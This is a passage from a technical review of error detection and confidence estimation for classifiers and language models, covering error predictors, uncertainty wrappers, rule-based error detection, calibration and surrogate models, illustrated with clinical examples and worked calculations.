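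In one example, a classifier predicted heart disease from 11 features and was right 85% of the time. The detector, which uses only the classifier's probabilities, flagged 30 test patients, or 13%. Its verdicts were right 87% of the time, only slightly better than the 85% it would have achieved by never flagging anyone. The Matthews correlation of 0.45 is more informative. The rounded figures are consistent with a test set of 230 patients with 35 errors, of which the detector caught 17. In that case, 57% of the flagged predictions were wrong, nearly four times the base error rate, but about half of the errors went unflagged.

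Maximising the Matthews correlation is a reasonable default, but, like AU-ARC, it doesn't account for how serious a missed error is. The invented signal from the start caught 12 of 26 errors with 20 flags. Suppose that with a lower threshold for suspicion it caught 18 with 40 flags. Its correlation would fall from 0.39 to 0.35, so SafetyCage would keep the higher threshold. But the lower one catches six more errors and raises 14 more false alarms, so a clinician who considers a missed error worse than two or three needless tests should prefer it.

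A clinic could instead set a limit on the error rate among unflagged predictions. Gogulapati chose thresholds this way, accepting one only if a statistical upper bound on that rate was below 5%. For a single threshold fixed in advance, and with no errors among m unflagged labelled cases, the 95% upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/m)

This falls below 5% once m reaches 59. Gogulapati's bounds had to hold for 315 rules at once, which raises the minimum to 171 error-free cases. With 1,000 labelled images, the entropy left 84.8% of test images unflagged, and the classifier was wrong on 2.1% of those. The combination that included distance left 80.6% unflagged, and with 250 labelled images it couldn't meet the 5% limit. The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same population as the labelled ones.

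SafetyCage offers three ways to examine a flagged case. The first is to find similar past cases in which the classifier wrongly gave the same output. When a network read a handwritten 9 as a 5, the program displayed the five most similar digits that the network had also misread as 5s. The second is to check whether the case is an outlier and, if so, which feature makes it one. In the heart disease example, that feature was the patient's extreme age. The third is to alter the input without changing its meaning. When a language model classified a hostile film review as positive, seven of ten paraphrases changed the classification to negative.

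Johnsen and colleagues present these as ways to generate hypotheses, and each example is a single case already known to be an error, which a clinician wouldn't know. The first method always returns past errors, so it would make a false alarm look as convincing as a real error. Including similar cases that the classifier got right would make the comparison fairer. The third method is a small version of the label share and also misses stable errors. A more systematic approach is to train a model to identify the cause of an error. *Why is the prediction wrong?* (Zhou, Blanchart and colleagues, 2023) does this with a decision tree whose readable rules separate errors of a weak classifier from those caused by overlapping classes.

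### Too few errors, reused data and new hospitals

A more accurate classifier makes fewer errors to learn from. Among 500 labelled patients, the diabetes network would make about 130 errors, but the breast cancer network would make only eight. Ye and Durrett's question-answering model was wrong on roughly 40% to 50% of the new questions, so even 100 labelled cases gave them around 40 errors. RED works better than most methods when errors are scarce. Its advantage over the maximum class probability was larger on datasets with few errors, probably because it makes only small corrections when it has little evidence. But it can't work if the classifier made no errors on the available data.

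The errors a clinic knows about may also be unrepresentative. If patients with a "diabetes" output get a confirmatory blood test and patients with a "healthy" output go home, the clinic will find most of its false positives and few of its missed cases. An error predictor trained on those records would predict almost no errors among "healthy" outputs.

Training RED on the classifier's own training data avoids the wait for new diagnoses, but a classifier is often more accurate on cases it has already seen. Suppose a network gives a group of patients a probability of 92%, and is right about 99% of such patients in training but only 75% in use. The average training residual is +0.07, but new patients need a correction of −0.17, so RED would raise scores that it should lower. Qiu and Miikkulainen trained RED on the classifier's training and validation data, and it still beat the baseline on most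 datasets, so the harm isn't always serious. The harm would probably be small for the diabetes network, which was wrong about 24% of the time in training and 26% in testing. Gogulapati, like Johnsen and colleagues, set aside separate data, which is safer but leaves fewer cases for training the classifier.

Distribution shift affects the error predictor as well as the classifier. When Ye and Durrett applied the random forest they had trained on misleading passages to TriviaQA and HotpotQA, it scored 72.9 and 71.4, below the 76.7 and 75.7 that the maximum class probability achieves with no training. A forest trained on either of those datasets did transfer to the other, with gains of just over one point. Rabanser and Papernot found that the classifier's own confidence also ordered predictions less well when a cancer detector was applied to tissue images from a different hospital.

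RED's variance can help identify unfamiliar records, but it doesn't detect every shift. If diabetes is more common at a new clinic but the patients' records look familiar, the variance stays low even though the learned corrections become wrong. Thresholds can also fail when a model still ranks cases well. One network that Chapagai and colleagues tested ranked Stanford X-rays well for pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), with an AUROC of 83%. But at the threshold chosen at the NIH, it detected less than 1% of cases at Stanford, compared with 42% at the NIH. They conclude that a hospital with a limited number of labelled cases should use them to reset thresholds and confidence scores before trying to learn from explanations.

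## Reliability warnings written as if-then rules

An error predictor such as RED might give a prediction a score of 0.57. That is a reason to be careful, but a clinician can't check the number against anything. A rule such as "if the patient ate within two hours of the glucose test, 60% of 'diabetes' outputs are wrong" (an invented example) is easier to act on. The clinician can ask when the patient last ate and, if it was within two hours of the test, repeat the test after a fast.

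A reliability rule needs a condition and an error rate, which is the share of wrong predictions among labelled cases that meet the condition. LINDA-BN's four rules have conditions but no error rates. The error rate has to be measured on fresh cases because, as with RED, rates measured on the classifier's training data tend to be too low. Searching through many candidate conditions biases the rates upward, because the search favours conditions that had high error rates partly by chance.

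### Uncertainty wrappers

Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, proposed enclosing a black box in a second program that estimates how likely each output is to be wrong. They separate errors due to the model's own limits from errors due to poor input or use outside the intended setting. For a program that reads traffic signs, rain is an input problem, and driving in a country with different signs is outside the intended setting. To build the part that deals with input quality, a developer follows these steps:

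1. Choose conditions that could affect the classifier and that a person can understand, such as rain, darkness or distance.
2. Record these conditions for labelled cases, along with whether the classifier was right.
3. Fit a decision tree that splits the cases into groups with different error rates.
4. Send fresh labelled cases down the tree and prune leaves that receive too few.
5. Give each leaf an upper confidence bound on its error rate.

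Suppose 200 fresh cases reach a leaf and the classifier is wrong about six of them. The observed error rate is 3%, but the true rate could be higher. The exact binomial bound is the rate u at which six or fewer errors would be only just improbable enough to rule out:

Σₖ₌₀⁶ C(200, k) uᵏ (1 − u)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 1 − confidence level

| Confidence level | Bound with 6 errors in 200 | Bound with no errors in 200 |
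|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 7.1% | 2.3% |
| 99.9% | 8.8% | 3.4% |

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) used leaves of at least 200 cases and a confidence level of 99.9% on German traffic signs. The data were series of photographs taken from a car approaching each sign, with realistic rain, darkness, dirt and other defects added. The classifier misclassified 7.9% of the images. A majority vote over successive images of the same sign reduced the error rate to 5.6%.

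They then gave the tree information about the series, such as the share of images that agreed with the vote. For 65.9% of cases, the resulting bound on the error rate was 0.72%, about an eighth of the average rate. Multiplying the error probabilities of successive images gave badly overconfident estimates, because a dirty lens can spoil every image in a series.

Studies of wrappers usually report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated error probability and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise). Lower scores are better. If a share e of predictions is wrong, assigning every case the average error rate gives a score of e(1 − e), so a wrapper is useful only to the extent that it scores lower than this. The table also includes two later examples, with error rates inferred from the same formula. The blood-cell rows show the best of several versions on the test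 data.

| Task | Error rate | Score with the average rate | Wrapper's score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, single images | 7.9% | 0.0726 | 0.0661 | 9% |
| Traffic signs, majority vote, no information about the series | 5.6% | 0.0526 | 0.0498 | 5% |
| Traffic signs, majority vote, with information about the series | 5.6% | 0.0526 | 0.0356 | 32% |
| Pedestrian detection | about 28% | 0.2028 | 0.1218 | 40% |
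| Blood cells, lymphocytes | about 0.5% | 0.00468 | 0.00255 | 46% |
| Blood cells, natural killer cells | about 0.7% | 0.00656 | 0.00429 | 35% |

Information about weather and image defects did little to help distinguish correct from incorrect readings of traffic signs. Most of the improvement came from checking whether successive images gave the same reading. This agreement resembles a label share computed from real photographs. It may work better than LINDA-BN's label share because each new photograph is taken closer to the sign and adds information that a perturbed copy does not.

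A decision tree splits data at hard thresholds, so a pedestrian 14.9 metres away and one 15.1 metres away can fall into leaves with very different error rates. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, tried five smoother alternatives on about 400,000 simulated test cases. Only a random forest had a better Brier score than the single tree (0.119 compared with 0.122), and all five looked far more overconfident than the tree.

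The scoring may explain part of that overconfidence. This kind of calibration score typically groups cases with identical estimates, and a smooth method can give almost every case its own estimate. A group of one case has an error rate of either 0% or 100%, so it looks badly calibrated even if the estimate is good. The scores fit this explanation, since they imply that the two methods with the worst Brier scores separated right from wrong detections almost perfectly.

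The medical test used blood samples from 100 healthy donors. Each sample had about 65,000 measured events, most of them cells. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks to recognise four cell types and gave each network a wrapper with 99% bounds. They added up the error estimates to get a range for the share of each cell type in a sample. The range was usually wider where the network's count was visibly off.

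Three samples show how an expert might use the warnings. In the first, the doubtful cells lay where the network was right and the human labels were wrong. In the second, two cell populations overlapped, so the remedy was a new blood sample or different markers. In the third, the network was wrong and the range was too narrow to include the true count, although the wrapper marked the right cluster of cells as doubtful. With only a single score for the whole sample, an expert could not have told these situations apart.

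None of these three studies compares the wrapper with the maximum class probability. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) does compare it with a baseline produced by the model itself, and also with conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The wrapper gave the most reliable error estimates for single predictions, though conformal prediction was not designed for that task. This 2023 study seems to be the most recent test of wrappers.

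### Error-detection rules

A wrapper gives every case an error estimate. Error-detection rules instead pick out cases where the classifier's output should be withdrawn. Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023), in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, developed them for programs that infer from GPS tracks whether someone is walking, cycling, driving or taking a bus or train. Such a program must misclassify anyone on a rented scooter, because "scooter" is not among its classes. A rule has the form

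error ← the classifier predicts class i, and at least one of the conditions for class i holds

People propose candidate conditions for the rules, and a program uses labelled data to select the useful ones. Conditions can come from knowledge of the subject, from other models or from the classifier's own outputs. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) gives an example in which a program labels a car both "Toyota" and "US". The two labels conflict, so a rule can withdraw "Toyota".

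They prove how withdrawing outputs changes precision and recall. Here these terms describe the classifier's outputs for one class, not the flags. Let P be the precision of the class (the share of its outputs that are right) and R its recall (the share of its true members that the classifier finds). Let s be the share of the outputs that meet the condition, and c the share of those that are wrong. Then

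gain in precision = s/(1 − s) × (c − (1 − P))

loss of recall = (1 − c) × s × R/P

Suppose the diabetes classifier outputs "diabetes" for 200 patients and is right about 140 of them. Another 35 patients have diabetes but get the output "healthy", so precision P is 70% and recall R is 80%. Forty of the 200 ate shortly before the test, and 24 of those 40 outputs are wrong, so s is 20% and c is 60%. Withdrawing the 40 outputs raises precision by 7.5 percentage points, to 77.5%, but lowers recall by 9.1 points, to 70.9%.

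The formula for precision also shows that a condition raises precision exactly when c is greater than 1 − P, the base error rate for that class. Any flag has to meet the same standard, but here the comparison is with other outputs of the same class. Withdrawing outputs can never raise recall, because it can't find new patients with diabetes. If the clinician orders another test instead of discarding the output, the result is 16 unnecessary tests instead of lower recall.

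Xi and colleagues let the user set the largest acceptable loss of recall. The program starts without conditions and repeatedly adds the condition that most increases the number of errors caught, as long as the loss stays within the limit. With a limit of 5 points, the rule for "diabetes" could withdraw at most eight correct outputs, so the program could not add the condition about meals. With a limit of 10 points, it could add that condition.

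A second kind of rule replaces the withdrawn output with another class. In the example, changing the 40 outputs to "healthy" would make 24 of them right instead of 16. But if 200 of the classifier's 235 "healthy" outputs were already right, the precision of "healthy" would fall from 85% to 81%. Shakarian and colleagues prove that precision always falls when the new label is right less often than the classifier's existing outputs of that class. A replacement is harder to find when there are many classes. The second most likely class may be even less likely than the original, so a program can detect a doubtful output without having a better one to replace it.

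On the GPS tracks, the rules detected errors with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.875 for the strongest existing classifier and up to 0.984 for others. F1 depends heavily on how common errors are. If a share e of predictions is wrong, flagging every prediction scores 2e/(1 + e), which is 0.40 when a quarter are wrong and 0.95 when nine in ten are. Some tests included movement types that the classifier had never seen and was bound to get wrong, so high F1 scores on those tests can partly reflect a high error rate.

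In the experiments by Xi and colleagues, the labelled data for the rules also either included the classifier's training data or consisted entirely of it. The resulting error rates can be good enough for choosing conditions, but a clinician shouldn't quote them as the chance that a new prediction is wrong.

Later studies applied the rules to images, and *Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach* (2024) applied them to forecasts of sudden price rises. The newest version, in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026), no longer needs people to propose conditions. A random forest uses a detected object's distance to typical examples of each class to estimate the probability that the detection is an error, and the rules are thresholds on that probability. This makes the rules easier to build for a new task, but people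 can no longer check them by looking at the scene, which was their main advantage over a score, because the distances are between internal features.

Shakarian and colleagues argue that logical conflicts should remain useful when the data change, because the labels "Toyota" and "US" can't both be right for the same image in any dataset. A conflict shows that at least one label is wrong, but not which one. If the program mainly gets countries wrong on a new set of images, "Toyota" could be right in most of the conflicts.

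### Calibrated Explanations

Calibrated Explanations, the method of Löfström and colleagues that *Fast Calibrated Explanations* speeds up, produces rules that end in a probability interval. An invented example is "if body mass index were below 30, the probability of diabetes would be between 41% and 49%". Unlike the intervals of BayesLIME, which describe the black box's outputs, these use true diagnoses. The procedure behind them is Venn-Abers calibration, introduced in *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012):

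1. Collect fresh patients with known diagnoses and record the classifier's score for each.
2. Add the new patient as if she were healthy. Fit the best step function that never decreases as the score rises (isotonic regression), and read off the probability of diabetes at her score. Call it p₀.
3. Repeat the fit as if she had diabetes, and call the result p₁.

One of the two fits used the patient's true diagnosis, and its probability is perfectly calibrated if she and the earlier patients are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The clinician doesn't know which fit that is, so the method reports both probabilities as an interval. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022) notes that the guarantee covers only calibration, and that a stronger general guarantee is provably impossible.

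In the 2012 experiments, a simplified version of the procedure had the best log loss (a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes) on seven of nine datasets. The method can therefore improve a classifier's probabilities, but it adds little to the maximum class probability for finding errors because, like temperature scaling, it keeps patients with the same output in the same order, apart from ties.

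*Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers* (2023) applies the procedure to decision trees that predict machine failures. Each path through a tree becomes a rule with an interval, whose width is meant to show how certain the probability is. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) similarly explains that the range widens when a small sample makes the fit unreliable.

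The width is easy to misread, though, because it shows only how far one more diagnosis could move the estimate, which is much less than the sampling error. For the leaf with six errors in 200 cases, the procedure gives error probabilities of 6/201 and 7/201, or 3.0% and 3.5%, if the fit doesn't merge that leaf with its neighbours. The 95% upper binomial bound for the same leaf is 5.8%. A leaf with a true error rate of 5% would show six or fewer errors in about one in eight samples of 200 cases, and in those samples the interval would lie below the true rate.

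The calibration groups patients by the classifier's score, not by the condition in the rule, so "between 41% and 49%" is an estimate of the rate of diabetes among patients with the same score as this patient's altered record. Readers could also mistake it for the rate among all patients with a body mass index below 30. No study appears to have tested whether, at the same predicted probability, predictions with wide intervals are wrong more often than those with narrow ones.

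### Anchors and LORE

Anchors and LORE also produce if-then rules, but their rules describe when the black box would repeat its output. An anchor is a condition under which the black box gives the same class to at least a chosen share of perturbed copies, often 95%. In Anchors, this share is called the rule's precision, although in this report's terms it is a kind of fidelity. Among the rules that reach the threshold, Anchors searches for the one that covers the most cases.

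Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) introduced LORE in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*. LORE generates artificial records near the one being explained, aiming for half to get the same output and half a different one, and fits a small decision tree to them. In their example, a bank's program refuses a loan of 10,000 to an unemployed 22-year-old without a car. The rule is that if an applicant is 25 or younger, has no job and asks for more than 5,000, the program refuses the loan. LORE also lists changes that would reverse the output, such as getting a car and a job as a clerk. Because LORE aims for an even split, the mix of outputs doesn't show how stable the prediction is.

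Neither method uses true outcomes, so a rule can be precise in a region where the black box is nearly always wrong. For example, the earlier classifier switches to "diabetes" at a scaled glucose of 0.40, although diabetes begins only at 0.60. If patients are spread evenly across glucose values, the anchor "if glucose is between 0.39 and 0.59, then diabetes" has a precision of 95%, because the classifier outputs "diabetes" for 95% of the patients in that range. All patients in that range are healthy, so the classifier is wrong about the same 95%.

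An anchor can still supply the condition for a reliability rule. A clinic could find the labelled patients who meet it, count the classifier's errors among them and compute a binomial bound on its error rate. Rules for neighbouring patients may contradict each other, as Bobek and Mozolewski showed, but the clinic could at least use the counts to see which rule covers more errors.

### Coverage, small samples and averages

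In the meals example, the rule catches 24 of the 60 wrong "diabetes" outputs and none of the 35 missed cases of diabetes. Catching the rest would take other conditions that someone has recorded. A wrapper covers every case, but it can't separate cases that differ only in something nobody recorded. The traffic-sign and blood-cell studies left out the check for use outside the intended setting because all their cases were within it, so their results don't show how well a wrapper recognises unfamiliar cases.

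Rules need a lot of labelled data. A clinic with 500 labelled patients could fill at most two leaves of 200 patients each. With smaller groups, a search easily finds conditions that have high error rates by chance. Suppose 25% of predictions are wrong, and a program tries 100 irrelevant conditions that each cover 20 patients. The chance that a given condition shows at least ten errors is 1.4%, but if the conditions are independent, the chance that at least one does is 75%. Testing the rules on new cases would reveal most of the false ones.

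A developer needs to correct the bounds for the number of leaves in the tree, much as Gogulapati corrected for 315 rules. To be 95% confident that all the bounds hold in a tree with 20 leaves, the developer can compute each one at 99.75% confidence, which raises the bound for six errors in 200 from 5.8% to 8.1%.

These calculations assume independent cases. The blood-cell study's 2.3 million calibration events came from only 33 donors, and Jöckel and colleagues suggest that this dependence between events may explain why the range was too narrow. Even if none of the 33 donors had shown a particular problem, the 99% upper bound on the share of people with that problem would be 13%. The traffic-sign study calibrated its wrapper on many altered images of 392 signs. If each sign counted as one case, the 99.9% bound would be 1.7% even with no errors, more than twice the 0.72% that Groß and colleagues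 report. Their bounds still showed no measurable overconfidence on test images of other signs.

A correct bound can still be misleading for a particular patient. Suppose all six errors in the leaf of 200 occurred among ten patients with kidney disease. The leaf's error rate is 3%, but for these patients it is 60%. At another clinic where half of the leaf's patients have kidney disease, the leaf's error rate would be 30%, even though the classifier's accuracy within each group is the same.

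*Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an audit from October 2026, provides evidence that such changes matter. It tested thresholds on a model's confidence that were supposed to keep accuracy at a promised level. A threshold calibrated in English kept accuracy at that level in only 8 of 51 locales (combinations of language and region). Fixed thresholds also failed after changes that made the model worse, and none of the retraining schedules prevented this. A leaf's bound offers the same kind of guarantee as these confidence thresholds and depends on the same assumption that new cases resemble the labelled ones. The audit recommends reviewing accepted decisions and resetting the threshold regularly, which for a wrapper would mean recounting the errors in each leaf.

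More splits can reveal subgroups such as the patients with kidney disease, but they leave fewer cases in each leaf, which loosens the bound. At the opposite extreme, *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) points out that always forecasting the overall frequency may not be calibrated within subgroups. To check probabilities for individual inputs, the paper uses simulated problems in which the true probability is known. A clinic can't make this check with real patients, because each patient has only one outcome.

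## Using one language model to estimate another's confidence

Suppose the clinic uses a commercial language model to sort referral letters into "urgent" and "routine". The model computes a probability for every possible next word, so a maximum class probability exists, but the company may not disclose it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) leaves the Claude and GPT-5 families out of a comparison for this reason. The clinic could ask the model to state its confidence as a number. It could also give the same letter to an open model, whose probabilities anyone can read, and use that model's confidence as an estimate. The open model is an unusual surrogate because nobody has fitted it to imitate the commercial one, so its fidelity depends on how similar the two models are.

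### The 2023 proposal

Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, used Llama 2 70B as a surrogate to estimate the confidence of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1.3. They used up to 250 multiple-choice questions from each of 12 datasets, on subjects such as medicine, law and physics. The commercial model supplied the answer, and the confidence score was the probability that Llama 2 gave to its own answer, even when the two answers differed.

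GPT-4's stated confidence was very coarse. It was 0.9 for half of the questions and took only eight different values in total, while Llama 2's probability took 1,456. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore also mixed the two:

(1 − α) × stated confidence + α × surrogate's probability

Suppose GPT-4 states a confidence of 0.9 for each of two letters, and Llama 2's probability is 0.95 for the first and 0.45 for the second. If Llama 2's probability gets a weight (α) of 0.4, the best value for GPT-4, the letters score 0.92 and 0.72, so the clinic knows to check the second letter first.

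| Score (AUROC for detecting errors) | GPT-3.5 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 51.4% | 63.7% | 64.6% |
| Llama 2's probability | 70.8% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| Stated confidence, with Llama 2 breaking ties | 70.8% | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| Mixture | 70.9% | 68.7% | 69.9% |

For GPT-4, the surrogate's probability alone was about one point better than the stated confidence. Most of the mixture's gain came from breaking ties between equal stated confidences, for which an α of 0.001 is enough. Sampling GPT-4 several times and combining its stated confidences gave 71.9%, and adding Llama 2 raised this to 74.1%.

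### Shared difficulty and shared mistakes

A surrogate model's probability can work as a confidence estimate for another model because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another. Shrivastava and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between GPT-4's and Llama 2 70B's correctness on the same questions. With the smaller Llama 2 13B, the correlation was 0.19.

In an invented example, a clinic flags the 40 of 100 letters on which the surrogate's probability is low. The commercial model gets 24 of the flagged letters and 57 of the other 60 right, so it makes 19 errors, 16 of them on flagged letters. The flags' precision is therefore 40%, about twice the base error rate of 19%.

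Then the company releases a better model, which gets 38 of the hard letters right and still 57 of the easy ones. The same 40 flags now catch two of its five errors, so their precision is 5%, the same as the base error rate. The surrogate still flags the letters it can't classify itself, but the commercial model can now classify nearly all of them. The 2023 results are consistent with this, since Llama 2's AUROC was lowest for GPT-4, the most accurate of the three models.

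The three errors on easy letters went unflagged both times. Perhaps those letters contain an abbreviation that usually means something harmless but means something urgent at this hospital. Both models read it with its usual meaning, and the surrogate gives "routine" a probability of 97%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 2's probability detected GPT-4's errors with an AUROC of only about 54%, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4's stated confidence.

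The clinic can also read the surrogate's probability for the commercial model's answer instead of its own. These invented cases show the difference when there are several possible answers:

| Case | Commercial model's answer | Surrogate's probability for its own answer | Surrogate's probability for the commercial model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for both models | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| Easy for the surrogate only | wrong | 90% | 5% |
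| Shared mistake | wrong | 95% | 95% |
| Too hard for the surrogate only | right | 30% | 20% |

Scoring the commercial model's answer catches the error in the second row, which the 2023 method would miss. Both scores miss the shared mistake, and both raise a false alarm in the last row.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. The rate was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If the commercial model makes ten errors and the surrogate also fails on six of those questions, then at a rate of 60% the surrogate would give the same wrong answer on three or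 four of the ten.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every good forecaster wrong in the same direction.

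### Error detection with a second model in 2026

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, scored the first model's answer by the second model's perplexity:

exp(−average log-probability of the answer's tokens)

For an answer of one token (a word or word piece), perplexity is 1 divided by the answer's probability, so a probability of 5% gives a perplexity of 20 and a probability of 90% gives 1.1. The models were open, had at most 8 billion parameters, and came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the second model's perplexity detected errors with an average AUROC of 72.7%, compared with 59.5% for the first model's entropy.

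The method was less useful for trivia questions. When Qwen 7B checked Mistral 7B's answers, the AUROC was 42%, worse than guessing, whereas using Mistral's own entropy gave an AUROC of 84.7%. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that the two models share. They did not test a checker that was less accurate than the model it checked, which is the usual situation when an open model stands in for a leading commercial one.

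A simpler check is to have the second model answer the question too and see whether the answers match. This worked about as well as perplexity on MMLU and far better on school mathematics problems (89.8% compared with 62.3%), but it takes more computation. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* that differences in meaning between several small models' answers could reveal errors that one model repeats in every sample.

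Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, did test smaller open models as checkers, mainly Qwen3-32B. They checked computer code and tool calls (commands that a language model sends to another program, for instance to book an appointment). They don't name the models whose outputs they checked. One of their scores measures how much the user's request raises the probability of a value in the call:

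log P(value | request and context) − log P(value | context alone)

Suppose a call books an appointment for today. If the surrogate gives "today" a probability of 80% with the request and 70% without it, the score is only 0.13, because "today" is likely even without the request. A date whose probability rises from 0.1% to 60% when the request is included scores 6.4, which is good evidence that the date came from the request.

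On one set of tool calls, this score reached AUROCs of 72% to 79% for three models, 7 to 28 points above their stated confidence. A different score, the surrogate's probability of "yes" when asked whether the call was correct, only matched stated confidence for the same three models on another dataset. Across five datasets, the "yes" probability beat the checked models' self-assessments by just 2.2 points. The lead was much larger on difficult programming problems (82.5% compared with 59.8%), but that surrogate was a large open model and the test covered only 139 solutions.

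Even within one model, reading the probability of an answer seems to work better than asking for a confidence number. On five of six datasets, Qwen3-32B's probability of "yes" had an AUROC 9 to 18 points higher than the confidence it stated in words.

The surrogate's advantage over repeated sampling depended on how much the checked model's output varied. Two closed models produced the same call in 94% to 96% of repeats, so sampling had an AUROC of only 57% to 62%, compared with 72% to 77% for the surrogate. For two open models with more varied output, sampling did about as well as the surrogate.

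A surrogate may give a higher probability to a wrong call with a default value than to a correct call that needs an unusual one. Zhao and colleagues therefore used labelled cases to decide whether a high probability should count for or against a call. Their method doesn't require training the surrogate, but a clinic would still need some known outcomes to use it safely.

*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result. It tested answers from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B on difficult benchmarks, with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B as the stand-in. The confidence estimate was the level of agreement among five answers sampled from the stand-in. Its AUROC was about 47%, slightly worse than guessing, while the larger models' stated confidence reached 61.0%. Because the test used agreement between samples, not token probabilities, it doesn't directly refute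 the 2023 proposal. The sampling method may also be at fault, since it stayed near chance on hard questions even when Hayes and colleagues judged Llama 3.1 8B's answers using that model's own samples.

An error predictor trained on labelled answers reached 86.3%. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) also used labels to improve on existing scores. Using another model's probability is therefore most attractive to a clinic with few labelled cases. There seems to be no published AUROC for an open model's token probabilities as a reliability signal for a named commercial model released in 2026, so the clinic would have to measure it.

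### Similar predictions for different reasons

A clinician may also want to know which sentence in a letter led to the output "routine", and might try to find it using the open model too. Chlenski and colleagues tested how well such findings carry over between 11 models, including Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models of several sizes, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The four benchmarks covered yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), logical relations between texts (ANLI), ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande) and reading exams (RACE).

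For a yes/no question, they computed each model's log-odds:

ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds ℓ, which measures the sentence's influence on the answer. *Prediction fidelity* is the squared correlation (r²) between two models' log-odds, and *attribution fidelity* is the r² between their changes in ℓ. For open models, they also compared internal signals such as attention, which controls how much a model draws on each earlier word.

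| What they compared between two models on BoolQ | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.718 |
| Influence of each sentence | 0.451 |
| Influence of each word | 0.168 |
| Average attention (open models only) | 0.904 |
| One model's average attention with the other's sentence influence | 0.002 |

Suppose two models both give "yes" a probability of 95%, so ℓ is about 2.9 for each. Removing the first sentence lowers one model's ℓ to 0.3 and leaves the other's at 2.8, while removing the second sentence does the reverse. An explanation taken from one model would be wrong about the other, even though their predictions match. Measurement noise can't explain most of the disagreement in the study, because repeated measurements of sentence influence agreed with an r² of at least 0.913. The attention result shows that two models can also have almost the same attention pattern and still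 depend on different sentences.

A surrogate model's probabilities may therefore help flag a commercial model's errors even when the surrogate's explanations can't be used. The probabilities only have to be lower, on average, when the commercial model is wrong, and this can hold even if the two models have quite different reasons for their answers. An explanation taken from the surrogate is false if the reasons differ, because it is a claim about what influenced the commercial model.

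The prediction fidelity of 0.718 still overstates how well a surrogate reproduces another model's confidence. Two models that mostly answer correctly will both have high log-odds when the true answer is "yes" and low log-odds when it is "no", which raises the r² even if their confidence varies independently within each group. Among questions with the same true answer, prediction fidelity fell to 0.498 for "yes" and 0.407 for "no", close to attribution fidelity. When both models were also right, prediction fidelity was only about 0.2, while attribution fidelity was above 0.5. Chlenski and colleagues did not test whether the surrogate's probability detected errors, and prediction fidelity can't replace that test.

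Borrowed explanations were more accurate when one sentence strongly supported the answer. In that third of passages, Qwen 2.5-14B identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for simple word overlap and 29% for chance. In the other two-thirds, Qwen's rate was 47%. Selecting the passages on which Qwen was most confident did not raise the rate, so a high borrowed probability is no reason to trust the borrowed explanation. The clinic can avoid relying on one by removing a sentence from the letter and querying the commercial model again, although if the interface returns only labels, the clinic will see an effect only when the label changes.

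### Bayesian networks built from a language model's judgements

A Bayesian network can combine several judgements from one language model. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, start with a statement that may be false and have the model generate related claims that support or contradict it. Each claim has a hidden variable, whether it is true, and an observed one, the model's confidence in it. A table estimated from labelled statements connects the two:

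| Model's confidence | Share of true statements | Share of false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 12% | 30% |
| 90% or more | 65% | 32% |

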